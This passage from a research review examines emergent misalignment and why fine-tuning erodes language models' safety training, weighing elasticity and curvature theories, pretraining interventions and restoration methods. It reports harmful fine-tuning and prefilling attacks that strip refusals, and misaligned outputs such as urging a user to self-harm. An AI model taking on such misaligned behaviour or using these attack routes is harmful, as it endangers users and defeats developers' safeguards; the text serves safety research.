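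The effect appears more common in the data than "two of 12" suggests. Three more models showed it with one seed, and one of these, Llama-3.1-70B, narrowly missed significance with the other (p = 0.051). Significance depended on noise as well as the size of the gap, so a gap of 1.34 points in one DeepSeek run was not significant, while a gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was. The count also applies only to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, though their test includes questions about harm and safety that are close to that training.

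#### Late and often avoidable

They also found that misalignment usually appeared late. In the runs with a significant effect, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which alignment did not differ significantly. In five of the seven runs, a model stopped at that checkpoint would have learned at least 90% of the task. Stopping early never worked for medical advice, because misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task.

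Choosing the last checkpoint without a significant difference is a lenient rule, because the test can miss a small but real difference and a checkpoint can pass by chance. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about early stopping. In their Qwen runs, misalignment began to grow while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code.

Still, the two explanations may describe changes that happen at different times. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, activations drifted towards an earlier state within the first few steps of harmless training. In Betley and colleagues' runs, secure and insecure code had similar effects at first and different ones later. Almost any fine-tuning may erode assistant training a little early on, while only bad data later produces a villainous persona. This is a guess, because the experiments used different models and measures,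 but it would explain why Giordani found movement towards the base model and Wang and colleagues found a villainous persona.

#### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that scored as better aligned before training lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60). This seems to favour erosion, as they may have had more alignment to lose. But initial alignment didn't predict the *extra* loss from insecure code compared with secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They conclude that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

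Part of the first correlation could also be a statistical artifact, because an error in the initial score affects both the starting level and the change from it. The pattern mostly disappears in the comparison with secure code, which avoids this problem.

### The same data in a base model

A base model has had no assistant training to lose, so the accounts make different predictions about it:

| | Base model trained on insecure code | Instruct model trained on insecure code |
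|---|---|---|
| Lost safety training | No more misaligned than after secure code | Moves towards the base model's level and stops there |
| New persona | Becomes misaligned | Can become worse than the base model |
| Both | Becomes misaligned, perhaps more easily because no assistant persona holds it back | Loses assistant traits and gains those of a bad character |

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on either insecure or secure code. The resulting models answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a small web application for the models to complete. In that setting, base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers. They did so much more often than base models trained on secure code, and more often than instruct models trained and tested in the same way.

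The referee who suspected RLHF objected, with some justification, that this test is too close to the training data. Betley and colleagues admit that a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a misaligned answer. They used a stricter filter for incoherent answers and checked by hand that most of the remaining ones contained more than bad code. Their reply to the referee quotes examples unrelated to security, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves. These results show that the effect can occur without assistant training, but they don't establish its exact rates.

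Schreiber and Goldstein's unfinished sentences are a fairer test, because a base model can complete them without pretending to write software. Their results allow four comparisons. Each number is the effect for one seed, and † marks statistical significance.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.34, 2.29† | 3.06†, 4.42† |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.34, 1.00† | 0.29, 0.24 |
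| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 instruct) | 0.99, 2.06† | 0.33, −0.37† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.22, 0.18 |

All three models with an inconsistent effect were base models, going by Meta's names for the Llama versions. This is hard to explain if emergent misalignment is only the loss of safety training. But base models aren't clearly more vulnerable either. In DeepSeek the effect was about twice as strong in the assistant version, while in Qwen3-30B and the larger Llama it was stronger in the base version. One reason may be that base models already complete some of these sentences badly, which leaves less room for them to get worse.

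#### Does the misaligned model resemble its base?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared seven misaligned Qwen models with the pretrained model, question by question, on 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour. All seven had significantly different scores from the pretrained model, so none had simply returned to it. But their scores were weakly correlated with the pretrained model's, at 0.30 on average. Questions that drew worse answers from the pretrained model tended to draw worse answers from the misaligned models too.

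A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Some questions probably lead any model to answer badly, so showing that the pretrained model has any special influence would require the same comparison with the instruct model. Zhang and colleagues also predicted part of the misaligned models' scores from activations recorded before the fine-tuning, about as well with the instruct model as with the pretrained one.

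Changing the base model is a more direct test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained four models on different data, including one that saw extra text about well-behaved AI. Before the harmful fine-tuning, some of the finished assistants were much better aligned than others. After it, all four were misaligned on each of three bad datasets, with comparably extreme answers. If bad data returned a model to what it learned in pretraining, the model that saw the extra text should have ended up less misaligned than the others.

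None of these studies makes the full comparison, which would require fine-tuning a base model and its instruct version separately on secure and insecure code, then asking all six models (including the two originals) the same plain-text questions. Lost safety training would be the better explanation if the insecure-code instruct model scored about the same as the untouched base model, and the insecure-code base model scored no worse than the secure-code base model. If both insecure-code models were misaligned in the same way and scored worse than the untouched base model, the insecure-code data must have added some of the misalignment.

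## Why further training might pull a model back towards pretraining

The comparisons so far show at most a partial return towards the base model, and they don't explain why fine-tuning would cause one. Two theories offer a reason for the loss of safety. One is based on the large amount of pretraining data and predicts a return. The other is based on the shape of the loss around the instruct model and predicts that fine-tuning will damage safety whether or not the model moves back towards its base version.

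### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models behave rather like springs. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than its alignment training did, can return it close to its state before that training. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour, and it is faster in models that have had more alignment training.

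The theory treats training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can compress it by giving short codes to likely tokens. The average code length per token is the pretraining loss measured in bits, so a lower loss means better compression.

The next premise is that the model compresses all its training data together. Call the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the later fine-tuning data D₃. The model then learns an average of their distributions, weighted by size:

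$$q=\frac{|D_1|\,p_1+|D_2|\,p_2+|D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|}.$$

Ji and colleagues also make two simplifying assumptions, that a model of limited size captures only the first part of each response and that the probabilities of responses follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in every dataset. They then derive that, as D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. Similarly, when someone pulls on two springs joined end to end, the stiffer one stretches less. In this analogy, a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring.

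#### Do the premises hold?

The inverse proportion is easy to check. Before the new data arrives, the model already gives D₁ and D₂ the shortest possible code in total. Near a minimum, a small movement hardly changes the total, so

$$|D_1|\,\Delta L_1+|D_2|\,\Delta L_2\approx 0,$$

where L is the average code length for a text from each dataset. The average change is indeed larger for the smaller dataset, in proportion to the sizes. But the two changes must have opposite signs, whereas the theorem says that both datasets get worse. The published proof reaches that result by dropping a term about as large as the answer. With the term restored, new data that is unrelated to both old datasets makes the alignment data slightly *easier* to compress, because it dilutes the pretraining data.

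Which dataset the model predicts less well after further training depends on what the new data contains. Suppose that 1,000 pretraining texts respond to a dangerous request and 100 of them refuse, while 9 of the 10 alignment texts refuse. A model that fits the pooled data refuses 109 times in 1,010, or 10.8%. Adding one text that complies lowers this figure slightly, which makes the alignment texts harder to predict and the pretraining texts easier. Adding a refusal instead does the reverse. In both cases, the change in how hard each text is to predict is roughly 100 times larger for the alignment data, but only the text that complies moves the model towards pretraining.

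The example also shows a problem with pooling. A model that refuses 10.8% of the time has barely been aligned, while real instruct models refuse nearly every request of this kind, because developers train on the alignment data last and recent training influences a model far more than its share of the data would suggest. The theory leaves out the order of training, so it can't explain why a small alignment dataset dominates the model's behaviour, or why an even smaller fine-tuning dataset can then displace it.

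### The resistance and rebound experiments

Elasticity could be real even if this derivation fails. To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had each checkpoint answer a set of held-out prompts, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones ("back") and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones ("forward"). The table gives the training losses for the first and third checkpoints, listing the "back" loss before the "forward" loss.

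| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| BeaverTails, safe answers | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

Training back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring checkpoints, though some of the gaps are tiny. The smallest is 0.1719 against 0.1721.

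A lower loss needn't mean that pretraining pulls the model back. The two losses are measured on different sets of answers, and if the earlier checkpoint writes more predictable answers, any model will have a lower loss on them. The later checkpoint has also been trained on more of this kind of data, including the examples used to train the earlier one. And the model is being trained back towards an earlier fine-tuned checkpoint, not the base model. A better test would train both checkpoints on both sets of answers, and repeat the experiment on a network with no pretraining, where any remaining gap couldn't come from a pull towards pretraining.

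To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 "positive" examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails in one experiment, and favourable and unfavourable film reviews in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour.

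The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. The pattern for film reviews held when the negative training used DPO. It also held when training on negative reviews came first, so the cause of rebound isn't specific to losing good behaviour.

Part of the faster fall may come from how the loss works. If a model gives an unsafe answer a probability *p*, training on that answer pushes the answer's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, so a model that gives it 1% gets a stronger push than one that gives it 40%. This would happen without any pull from pretraining. It wouldn't explain why the most heavily aligned models ended up worst, but neither would a simple return to pretraining, which should bring all of them to the same level. The spring analogy doesn't explain it either, because a larger alignment dataset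 is a stiffer spring and should give way less.

In another experiment, models aligned on more data did keep more of their alignment after further training. *LoX* (2025) aligned models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned them. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model aligned on 22,500 examples and 15% of the time against the one aligned on 65,600. The fine-tuning used school mathematics rather than unsafe answers, which may explain why the result differs from that of the previous experiment. More alignment data might protect a model against unrelated training but still allow opposite examples to reverse the alignment quickly.

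#### A test on benign data

A flattening curve is indirect evidence that a model has approached its pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly compared the outputs of fine-tuned models with those of the pretrained model. They fine-tuned two instruct models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, selected in different ways by the size of each example's gradient.

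| Model and examples used | KL divergence from pretrained model | KL divergence from instruct model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
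| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against the Qwen model and 3.2% against the Llama model. In both families, the less safe models were closer to the pretrained model, as we would expect if fine-tuning partly returned them to it. But the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks such as classification, whose answers are much shorter than an instruct model's usual ones. Training on them might bring a model closer to its pretrained version mainly by making it terse. Whichever explanation is right, Bach and colleagues found less harm when they avoided these examples.

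Their evidence on the direction of the gradients is weaker. The cosine between the gradients and the direction back to the pretrained model was close to zero over all the weights, so in each part of the model they kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was then 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate ones. There was no difference in the middle layers. The sign is also a problem, because training moves weights against the gradient. If "gradient" has its usual meaning in the paper, a positive cosine means that these examples push the model away from its pretrained version.

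### Bent into the sensitive directions

The second theory doesn't involve the base model. Springer and colleagues argue that training on an unrelated task, which at first misses the few directions that matter for safety, then curves towards them. The argument needs three conditions:

- **Few sensitive directions.** Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in the weights and hardly at all on the rest.
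- **A harmless start.** The first fine-tuning step is almost at right angles to those directions.
- **Coupling.** As the model moves, the fine-tuning gradient changes, and the change points partly into the sensitive directions. The constant γ measures how strongly.

If *g* is the gradient at the start and the matrix *H* describes how it changes from place to place, then after a short training time *t* the weights have moved by

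$$-t\,g+\tfrac{t^{2}}{2}\,Hg+\dots$$

The first term misses the sensitive directions. The second doesn't, so movement in those directions grows as t². The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, which gives

$$\text{safety lost}\;\gtrsim\;\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{\gamma t^{2}}{2}\Big)^{2}=\tfrac18\,\gamma^{2}t^{4}.$$

Doubling a short training time would therefore multiply the damage by 2⁴, or 16. A model could pass an early safety check and then deteriorate quickly.

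A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how this works. Suppose that the safety loss is ½λy², which depends only on *y*, and that the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient lies entirely along *x*, so training appears not to affect safety. But as *x* grows, the cxy term causes *y* to change too. After time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8.

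#### Gaps in the bound

The t⁴ bound is less secure than the example suggests. The proof approximates the loss of safety with an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³, which is bigger than t⁴ when *t* is small. The first step is also only almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so early on its small component along them can matter more than the bend.

The safe region may bend too. Suppose the loss of safety in the example were ½λ(y − cx²/2)² instead of ½λy². All three conditions still hold at the start, but the model now follows the floor of a curved valley and loses almost no safety. To exclude such cases, an appendix to the paper adds the requirement that the training path bend into the sensitive directions faster than those directions rotate. With that requirement, the theory describes one way safety can collapse, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that collapse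 is "structurally inevitable".

The proof also assumes that the instruct model's answers to safety prompts are already ideal, so any change to them counts as damage. It would be enough to assume that safety falls at least as fast as the sensitivity matrix implies. But real instruct models aren't perfectly safe, and benign fine-tuning can sometimes make them safer, as Hawkins and colleagues found when they trained Qwen models in several languages.

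#### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A judge model then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
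| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They also computed an overlap score, which estimates how far each finished update had moved in the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, bad advice and harmful answers generally produced higher scores than benign data. But the score doesn't reliably predict harm. Training on mathematics problems gave a low score, yet it made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. Under LoRA, overlap had no clear link to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new strong directions to the weights, so the original model's sensitive directions no longer describe the fine-tuned model well.

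The sensitivity matrix had a few large values and many small ones, which gives the first condition some support. However, the matrix was estimated from only 100 safe answers. If each answer contributed one gradient, at most 100 of the matrix's 4,096 values could have been above zero, so some concentration was guaranteed.

None of these results test whether updates bend towards the sensitive directions during training. The overlap score measures the final update, not the path to it, and a larger update will tend to score higher whatever its direction. Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether damage grew as t⁴, and they didn't compute the coupling because it required too much compute. A first test that needs fairly little compute would be to start a run at right angles to the sensitive directions and score harmfulness every few steps.

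### Return, displacement or ordinary forgetting

If elasticity is right, fine-tuning on almost anything should move a model's outputs towards those of its base version, and the effect should grow with the amount of pretraining. The curvature theory predicts only displacement, meaning that the model will leave a region on which safety depends, in a direction that depends on the new task. If the base model happens to lie in that direction, the two theories will look alike.

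Some of the earlier evidence supports each theory. Elasticity would predict the drift along the reversion direction in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates resembled mathematics updates more than they resembled a reversed instruct shift, which fits displacement better.

Catastrophic forgetting is an older explanation. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network trained on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one. The new loss measures only performance on the new task, so training can overwrite weights that the old task used. On this view, safety fades because the new data does not reinforce it. The curvature theory can be read as a more detailed account of the same process, since it explains how training on a new task can change weights that it seemed to avoid.

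Forgetting can also look like a return to pretraining. If further training overwrites the changes that taught a model to refuse, the model may fall back on habits it learned in pretraining. The effect on pretraining knowledge could help distinguish forgetting from elasticity. Forgetting can destroy that knowledge too, while elasticity implies that it should change least. Guo and colleagues saw general knowledge collapse after full fine-tuning on Alpaca, which looks much more like forgetting.

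The other difference is the effect of replay, a standard remedy for forgetting that mixes a little of the old data into the new. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) trained several safety-tuned models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2% in every model. So few examples had this effect despite hundreds of billions of tokens of pretraining, so recent training mattered more here than the total amount of data.

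### Putting safety into pretraining

If fine-tuning pulls a model back to what it learned in pretraining, safe behavior learned during pretraining should survive fine-tuning. Several groups have pretrained models to test this, though all the models are small by current standards.

#### Values lasted better than refusals

Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In some of them, about 10% of the documents contained a short first-person reflection on how well the preceding text fit a written set of values. One model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage, but the same text contributed to the loss in both cases. A third was trained on them at both times. All the models then had the same instruction tuning.

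The models trained on reflections from the start followed the written values best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, they also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. After the chemistry training, every model scored worse on both tests, but these models still did best. Their refusals collapsed, however, as did those of the other models.

This is close to what we would expect if further training pulls a model back towards pretraining. The models learned values from the reflections during pretraining and learned refusals from instruction tuning, and the values lasted better. But the researchers tested the two differently, which could affect the comparison. They measured values by the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice answers, and refusals by what it wrote. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer reliably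 answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to begin the answer for them.

The model that saw reflections only at the end of pretraining never gained an advantage in the moral dilemmas, so the experiment also can't show whether values learned late would have faded faster. The values learned early may have lasted because of when the model learned them, or because it learned them better.

Pretraining alone wasn't enough to produce the effect either. Most of the advantage in the dilemmas disappeared when the instruction data gave ordinary answers to the same prompts, instead of answers that expressed the same character as the reflections. A return to pretraining might therefore restore good values only if something in the prompt still elicits the character associated with them.

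#### Earlier isn't always better

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety material, such as rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals. The models saw only safe text until this material was added, which happened at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. After further training on mathematics, the models that had seen the material from the beginning or after 20% were the most robust under ordinary sampling. Before the mathematics training, introducing it after 20% or 60% had worked best.

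This fits the idea that what a model learns early lasts longer, but starting safety material earlier also meant training on more of it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models, so leaving out harmful text doesn't seem to give a model safe behavior to return to.

*Alignment Pretraining* made a similar comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the training text, cut the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So the effect of pretraining outlasted normal assistant training. However, adding the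 documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, and as described earlier, harmful fine-tuning made all the finished assistants misaligned. A simple pull towards pretraining also can't explain why the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after assistant training.

#### Where the protection failed

*Beyond Safe Data* provides the most direct test of fine-tuning. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge the safety of its own text every hundred words or so. One version was trained to do this in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and another only in instruction tuning. Both kept the behaviour after fine-tuning on mathematics. Under harmful fine-tuning, the version trained only in instruction tuning quickly lost it, while the other kept it for longer. This supports the idea that further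 training pulls a model back towards pretraining, or at least the more modest idea that a behaviour trained over billions of tokens is harder to overwrite.

But the protection depended on steps taken by the company running the model. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original instruction examples into the fine-tuning data, and afterwards changed the chat template so that every answer began with a safety judgment. With both measures, 0% of answers were unsafe after benign training and 7% after harmful training, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave both measures out.

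The same paper tested what happens when the pretraining text contains no harmful answers for a model to return to. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text about an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a harmful answer named a drug for causing a given injury. They removed every such statement from the text but kept statements that a particular drug has a dangerous side effect. Instruction tuning taught the models to refuse harmful requests, yet after benign fine-tuning they answered 43.2% of them. The models had learned to infer which drug causes an injury from statements about each drug's side effects. Removing every mention of dangerous effects reduced the figure to nearly zero but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

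A model can therefore stop refusing and give harmful answers that never appeared in its pretraining text. Even if fine-tuning did return a model to its pretrained state, its behavior would depend on everything it can infer from that text, and cleaning the data only partly controls what it can infer.

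## Whether safety training is erased or only suppressed

A model that has stopped refusing may still contain most of what safety training built. Researchers usually test this by trying to restore the refusals with as little help as possible. If a few examples or a single direction in the activations is enough, the rest of what safety training built was presumably still there. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory similarly in the 1880s by measuring how much less time he needed to relearn a list than to learn it.

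As noted earlier, quick recovery means little without a control that never had the safety training. If *n* is the number of examples a model needs to reach a chosen refusal rate, the saving is

$$1-\frac{n_{\text{tuned}}}{n_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose a fine-tuned model needs 10 examples, its base model needs 1,000, and an assistant without safety training needs 12. The fine-tuned model needs 99% fewer examples than the base model but only 17% fewer than the assistant. Almost everything that survived fine-tuning would then be knowledge of how to be an assistant, whereas the test was meant to detect surviving safety training.

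Restoration methods also differ in how much safety training they add to the model. A fixed phrase adds hardly any, while weights copied from the original model may add all of it. The more a method adds, the weaker its success is as evidence that some of the original safety training survived fine-tuning.

### One phrase or one example

Guo and colleagues started each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase, which cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without any training. They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the fine-tuned model must have kept its own. This argument holds for knowledge in general, but a base model might also continue the phrase as a refusal, because it was trained to continue text consistently.

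They also copied activations between the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version, and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. The method partly guarantees this result, because the state after the final layer determines the next token almost by itself, so replacing it is bound to change the answer.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals in damaged models by training each one for ten passes on a single example, a request for help bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

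| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Then one refusal | After dialogue summaries | Then one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

The models' scores on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for hardly changed, but all three ended up safer than they were originally. If the example had only uncovered Mistral's old safety training, harmful requests should have succeeded about 23.6% of the time, not 16.4%, so at least part of the effect seems to be a new tendency to refuse. The usefulness tests covered tasks such as database queries and school mathematics, so they would be unlikely to reveal that a model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

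Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the gradients of safety examples, which lie mostly in a few directions, the main ones nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. But even a model that never had safety training would show some of this opposition, because making a refusal more likely makes compliance less likely. Training also pushes hardest towards answers to which a model assigns low probability, as in the rebound experiments, so a single refusal example corrects the most badly damaged models the most.

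### Adding weights or directions

Another approach is to take safety from a model that still has it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics, then added a "safety vector" to the resulting weights. The difference between the instruct model and the base model would have been the obvious choice, but it also contains helpfulness. They therefore trained a copy of the chat model on 100 harmful questions and answers to make it unsafe, and used

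$$v=W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Adding half of *v* lowered the average rate of harmful answers on three existing safety tests from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The rate also fell on a new test that the team wrote, but that result is less independent because the 100 questions used to make the unsafe copy came from the same test.

The safety vector is a harmful fine-tuning shift with its sign reversed. Its success suggests that benign and harmful training damage safety partly in the same direction, which fits the overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found between updates from mathematics training and harmful training. The vector's success is much weaker evidence that safety survived in the fine-tuned models. The vector carries information from an intact model, so adding it might make a model refuse even if none of that model's own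 safety training were left. Bhardwaj and colleagues could have checked this by adding the same vector to an assistant that had never had safety training.

#### An honesty direction

A direction in the activations contains far less information than a full set of weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to correct a misaligned version. To find the direction, they wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user then asked about it. The model answered each scenario twice, once instructed to report truthfully and once instructed to deflect. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations from both sets of answers, which gave them the direction and a boundary between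 honest and dishonest activations.

They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which produced emergent misalignment. They steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. One method moved these activations to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflected them across the boundary, so the most dishonest activations moved furthest. MASK, the honesty test, checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

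| Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| Misaligned | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| Misaligned, steered to target | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Misaligned, steered by reflection | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

Honesty rose well above its original level, while at best about half of the misalignment disappeared. As a control, the team also steered the original model. Steering to the target raised its honesty from 53.6% in that test to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%, so steering adds honesty as well as restoring it. With either method, the original and misaligned models ended up within two points of each other. The final level therefore seems to depend mostly on the steering, not on how much honesty each model had kept.

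Steering to the target also lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 82.2 to 65.8, because many ordinary activations fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary and the method moved them too. Reflection lowered the score only to 78.9.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning left the honesty direction in place. The misaligned model still responds to it, but a base model might do the same. Lu and colleagues added the assistant axis from instruct models to two base models, which changed the characters those models wrote. The honesty direction may likewise depend on a distinction the model learned in pretraining. If so, its survival would reveal little about safety training.

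The limited effect on misalignment suggests that dishonesty was only part of what had changed. OpenAI reduced misalignment in GPT-4o much further, to below 1%, by adding an assistant feature.

#### When a direction fails

The training behind a behaviour may have survived even if adding a direction doesn't restore that behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial puzzles with two acceptable answers. They labelled one answer "aligned" and trained the model for 3,000 steps to prefer it. Ten steps of further training on a single type of puzzle then made the model give the other answer much more often.

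Shifting the aligned model's activations along the direction that separated the two versions cut its aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Shifting the misaligned model's activations the opposite way raised its aligned answers only from 55% to 64%. Ten steps could hardly have erased everything 3,000 steps taught, so shifting activations along a single direction can fail to restore a preference that is probably still there.

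### Restoring safety through shared geometry

Blocking the reversion direction limits the damage while fine-tuning is under way. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, instead repair the finished model. Their method relies on a similarity they found between instruct models and their fine-tuned versions. (They call the instruct model the "base model", but they didn't compare either version with the pretrained model.)

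Researchers measured the loss on each of 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. Across three model families, the correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on other data such as code, medical questions and everyday instructions. They infer that safety behaviour occupies a distinct region of the loss landscape, which fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged.

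But the correlation can be high even if a model has completely lost its safety. If the losses on three harmful answers fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 2, 3 and 4, all three answers would become far more likely, but the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.995 after LoRA fine-tuning, although the share of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. The examples are described as harmful instructions, with no mention of answers, so the losses may cover only the requests. In that case, they measure how predictable the wording is, which fine-tuning is unlikely to change much. Comparing the instruct model with its pretrained version on the same examples would show whether the similarity has anything to do with safety training.

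The repair itself makes harmful text less likely while protecting what the model has just learned. It changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},$$

where the gradient points in the direction that raises the loss on harmful examples fastest. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss on useful examples curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions that matter to the useful task and enlarges it in directions that don't. Because *H* is far too large to invert for a whole language model, the team approximates the inverse and applies it only to the LoRA weights.

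In models fine-tuned on Dolly, this repair lowered the rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 21.4% to 0% for Llama 2 7B. Safe LoRA left the Llama-3.1 model at 11.0%. The repaired models also kept, or nearly kept, their scores in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

The Llama-3.1 repair was much less complete when the team began the model's answers with a few words that weren't a refusal. With this prefilling, attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time against the original model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. The repair recovered about half of the lost resistance to prefilling, compared with 93% of the loss on ordinary harmful requests. If it had only uncovered the original safety mechanism, one would expect resistance to both kinds of attack to recover by similar amounts. The repair probably also built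 a new, shallower tendency to avoid harmful answers, which the same procedure might create in a model that had never been safe.

### Realigning with different data

If a model's earlier good behaviour is only suppressed, retraining might bring it back even when the new data has little to do with the data that suppressed it. To test this, Askin and colleagues wrote twelve datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), with a good and a bad answer to every request. They misaligned Llama, Qwen and OLMo models by training them on the bad answers from each dataset, then retrained every misaligned version on the good answers from each dataset in turn.

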